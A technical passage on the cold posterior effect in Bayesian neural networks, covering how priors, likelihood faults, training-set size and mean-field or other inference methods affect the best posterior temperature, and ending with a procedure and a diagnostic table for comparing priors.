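In the single-weight model, cooling to $T = 0.1$ gives exactly the ordinary posterior with prior and noise variances both equal to 0.1. Someone who prefers $T = 0.1$ in this model may have set both variances ten times too high. Classification has no such exact equivalence, but Adlam and colleagues argue that cooling often expresses the reasonable belief that relabelling the training images would teach us little.

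### What the size of the training set reveals

The prior enters the log posterior once, while the likelihood adds a term for every example. A fault in the prior should therefore matter less as the training set grows, unlike a fault in the likelihood.

A variation on the single-weight model shows how a wrong prior and a wrong noise variance affect the best temperature differently. The assumed prior variance and noise variance are both 1. In the first case, the true weights have variance 0.1, so the prior is too wide. In the second, the prior is right but the true noise variance is 0.1. The best temperature makes the posterior variance equal to the average squared error of the posterior mean. With $n$ observations, it is $(n + 0.1)/(n + 1)$ in the first case and $(0.1n + 1)/(n + 1)$ in the second.

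| Observations | Best $T$, prior variance too large | Best $T$, noise variance too large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Noci and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on SVHN, without augmentation. They sampled the posterior for random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images, keeping the total number of gradient steps the same. They had found no cold posterior effect on the full dataset, but they found one on the subsets, and it was stronger for smaller subsets. This matches the column for a bad prior.

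They found the same trend in a toy problem with two clusters of points, centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1), where a straight line is the best classifier. A network with one hidden layer can represent that line, but its average prediction had a more complicated boundary at $T = 1$ than at $T = 0.01$. They suggest that the standard Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions. The toy problem is very small, but it is the cleanest evidence against the prior in this dispute because its data were not curated or augmented and they used full-data sampling.

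Reinforcement learning may be a useful further test, because an agent starts with few observations. *Priors Matter* found that cooling helped in this setting too, using 50 random seeds at each temperature. People do not label this data, so curation cannot explain the benefit.

Noci and colleagues conclude that curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the cold posterior effect alone, so no single fix is likely. Results with better priors support this only in part. Heavy-tailed priors removed the effect in fully connected networks, while correlated priors improved the performance of residual networks but made the effect stronger.

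### Mean-field inference can cause the effect by itself

Even with a correct prior and a correct likelihood, cooling can help if the inference method is crude. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, for linear regression, mean-field variational inference makes underconfident predictions on data like the training data, even though it understates the variance of the weights. Cooling improves these predictions.

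Let $\Sigma$ be the exact posterior covariance of $P$ weights and $S$ the diagonal mean-field covariance. The best mean-field variance for each weight is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$, so $\mathrm{tr}(S\Sigma^{-1}) = P$, the same as $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\Sigma^{-1})$. With $N$ training inputs in the rows of $X$, noise variance $s^2$ and prior variance $\sigma^2$, we also have $X^\top X = s^2(\Sigma^{-1} - I/\sigma^2)$. The average excess in predictive variance over the training inputs is then

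$$\frac1N\,\mathrm{tr}\big((S-\Sigma)X^\top X\big) = \frac{s^2}{N\sigma^2}\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - \mathrm{tr}\,S\big) \ge 0.$$

The more the method understates the total variance of the weights, the more it overstates the uncertainty of predictions on the training inputs.

Suppose all four training inputs are the same vector of length 1 with $P$ equal coordinates, and the prior and noise variances are both 1. Cooling multiplies the mean-field variances by $T$ and does not change the means, so for any given input, some temperature gives the exact variance.

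| Weights | Test input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | $T$ that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | same as training | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 2 | perpendicular to training | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 1,024 | same as training | 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.2 |
| 1,024 | perpendicular to training | 1.00 | 0.996 | 1.0 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field predictions are almost as uncertain as the prior's. The data constrain only one direction in weight space, and the mean-field method, which treats the weights separately, narrows each weight's distribution only slightly.

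Odgers and colleagues confirmed the pattern on standard regression datasets, using 500 fixed basis functions so that they could compute the exact posterior. On test data similar to the training data, the mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones at a temperature below 1, by every measure they used. Test data unlike the training data always required a higher temperature, often above 1. The researchers also trained two neural networks on a sine curve with IVON, a recent mean-field optimiser. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the network with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars than the one with 16. The theory covers only linear models, so the network result is preliminary evidence.

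### Why wide mean-field networks can ignore the data

In a neural network, the average prediction can be wrong as well as the variance. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues showed in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) that the predictions of some mean-field networks approach those of the prior as the network widens.

Suppose a network has one input, one hidden layer of $H$ tanh units and no biases, with prior variance 1 for the input weights $u_j$ and $1/H$ for the output weights $a_j$. The variational method could always return the prior itself, with zero divergence, so the divergence of the best fit cannot exceed the expected log likelihood that a perfect fit would gain over the prior. With two targets of size 1 and noise variance 0.1, that gain is at most 20 nats, however wide the network.

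Under the mean-field approximation, $a_j$ and $u_j$ are independent, so the average output at $x = 1$ is $\sum_j E[a_j]\,E[\tanh(u_j)]$. Because tanh is an odd function, a unit contributes nothing to this average unless the means of both its weights move away from zero. Moving them adds $\frac{H}{2}\sum_j E[a_j]^2 + \frac12\sum_j E[u_j]^2$ to the divergence. If this added divergence is at most 20, the average output is at most $20/\sqrt H$. The targets have size 1, and this limit is 2 with 100 units but 0.02 with a million.

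In the wide limit, the exact posterior fits the data because it matches Gaussian process regression. A practitioner who saw the wide mean-field network fail to fit the data might blame the Gaussian prior, but the exact posterior uses the same prior.

### Four priors and seven inference methods

The most direct comparison of priors with inference methods is *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Joshua Cheng, James Odgers and Vincent Fortuin. They tested Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors, using small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They used no data augmentation and varied the temperature from 1 to $10^{-7}$ for each combination of prior, method and dataset. They averaged every result over three random seeds and used SGD with weight decay as the baseline.

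The seven methods belong to three groups:

- Bayes by Backprop and IVON are mean-field variational methods.
- The linear Laplace approximation adds one step to the ordinary one: it replaces the network by its first-order expansion around the MAP estimate. They ran it only with the priors that the software supports.
- The other four train a set of networks together. Each network moves towards high posterior density, while a repulsive term pushes the networks apart. Stein variational gradient descent and Wasserstein gradient descent define this repulsion differently, and each has one version that separates the networks' weights and one that separates their outputs.

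For any one method and dataset, the curves of accuracy against temperature for the four priors largely overlapped, even though a Cauchy and a Gaussian have very different tails. Log likelihood, calibration error and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) differed slightly more between priors in some cases, such as Wasserstein gradient descent on FashionMNIST. Results differed much more between inference methods than between priors.

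| Method | Effect of cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field (both) | large improvement | weakest, even at the best temperature |
| Linear Laplace | varies | good log likelihood, poor calibration |
| Networks repelled by weights | very little | strong, often matching or beating SGD |
| Networks repelled by outputs | slight improvement | strong, often matching or beating SGD |

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then spending effort on simple prior families. For a scalable method, they suggest Wasserstein gradient descent at a low temperature.

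They are careful not to conclude that priors are unimportant. They fixed the scale of each prior throughout and tested no correlated, functional or learned priors. They did little tuning, adjusting only the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size. They chose these settings by validation accuracy, which may have hurt the uncertainty scores and probably caused some spikes in the Laplace approximation results.

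The conclusion is also limited because none of the seven methods is MCMC. Heavy-tailed priors had changed results in fully connected networks under SG-MCMC, while mean-field inference in the same project was nearly insensitive to the prior. The new experiments may therefore show that these approximations hide differences between priors. The practical advice is the same either way for someone who has to use one of them.

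### How far the cheap methods are from the posterior

Izmailov and colleagues measured how well methods that need less computation than HMC reproduce its predictions on CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. The last column is half the summed absolute difference between the method's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two, which gives a realistic limit on how closely any method can match HMC.

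| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SG-MCMC, best variant | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network, SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble is closer to the exact posterior than mean-field inference, even though only mean-field inference includes the prior in its objective as Bayes' rule requires. Experiments on priors that use mean-field inference therefore provide less information about the priors than those that use SG-MCMC.

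### A procedure for comparing priors

1. **Clean up the likelihood.** Leave out augmentation, or average the class probabilities over altered copies. Replace batch normalisation and switch off dropout. In regression, estimate the noise variance instead of assuming it.
2. **Test the inference on artificial data.** Draw weights from the prior, use the network to label real inputs, and run inference on the result. Repeat this for several draws. If a temperature other than 1 is clearly best on average, the inference method is at fault.
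3. **Vary the prior under one inference method.** Use the most accurate method available, on a smaller network if necessary. Include at least two Gaussian variances, a heavy-tailed prior and, for images, a correlated one. Give each family the same budget for tuning its scale, since a comparison at one fixed scale may only show which scale suits which family.
4. **Vary the inference method under one prior.** Include one method that is not mean-field.
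5. **Add baselines.** Train a single network with tuned weight decay, and an ensemble with as many members as the Bayesian method has samples, or with the same total computation. If the Bayesian network loses to both, the ranking of its priors has little practical importance.
6. **Vary the temperature and the training set size.** Try $T$ = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and one value above 1, on the full training set and on about an eighth of it, with the same number of gradient steps.
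7. **Report several scores.** Use accuracy, log likelihood, calibration error and performance on corrupted or shifted inputs. Choose step sizes and other settings by validation log likelihood, because choosing by accuracy can ruin the probabilities.
8. **Check convergence on predictions.** Compute $\hat R$ for the predicted probabilities on test inputs as well as for the weights.
9. **Use at least three seeds,** and compare the gaps between priors with the spread between seeds.

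Calibration error and log likelihood can rank priors differently. As Nabarro and colleagues point out, if a network gives an event a probability of 0.001% and it happens 0.1% of the time, the calibration error barely changes, but the log likelihood penalises the mistake heavily. Predicting 40% for something that happens 60% of the time raises the calibration error a lot, but the log likelihood penalises it only lightly. Log likelihood is the better guide if rare errors have serious consequences.

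The convergence check should focus on predictions because many weight vectors compute the same function. In the HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, although it was very large for some individual weights. Chains with different weights but similar predictions are usually good enough for comparing priors.

Shifted inputs can reverse the ranking of temperatures as well as the ranking of methods. On MNIST images with strong added noise, a single HMC sample at $T = 1$ classified about 20% correctly, compared with nearly 60% for an SGD network. HMC at $T = 0.001$ closed the gap. Izmailov and colleagues found that changing the prior's scale did not close the gap at $T = 1$, but in their later work a prior matched to the input covariance helped.

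### Which patterns implicate the prior

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Priors rank the same way under several accurate methods, with gaps larger than the spread between seeds | the prior matters |
| A new prior improves predictions at $T = 1$ and moves the best temperature towards 1 | the old prior was at fault |
| The best temperature is near 1 on the full dataset and falls on small subsets | the prior is at fault |
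| The best temperature stays well below 1, or falls, as data are added | the likelihood overstates the noise |
| Cooling helps only with augmentation, whatever the method | the likelihood, or a prior that lacks the same invariance |
| Cooling helps under mean-field inference but not under MCMC | the inference method |
| Priors differ under MCMC but not under mean-field inference | the prior matters, and mean-field inference hides it |
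| Priors differ only on shifted inputs | the prior controls weights that the training data leave free |
| Nothing differs anywhere | the data and architecture dominate, or the priors imply similar functions |

A prior that removes the cold posterior effect is an improvement only if it also improves predictions at $T = 1$. A prior can remove the effect by worsening predictions from the cold posterior while leaving those at $T = 1$ unchanged, as heavy-tailed priors did in convolutional networks. Priors should therefore be compared by their predictions at $T = 1$, and the temperature curve should be used only to locate the fault.

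When the posterior predictions agree under all the priors, a prior predictive check can show why. If functions sampled from the different priors look alike, the priors are nearly the same despite their different formulas, and a more informative test would need a correlated or learned prior. If the sampled functions clearly differ, the data have outweighed the prior, at least for inputs like those in the test set.
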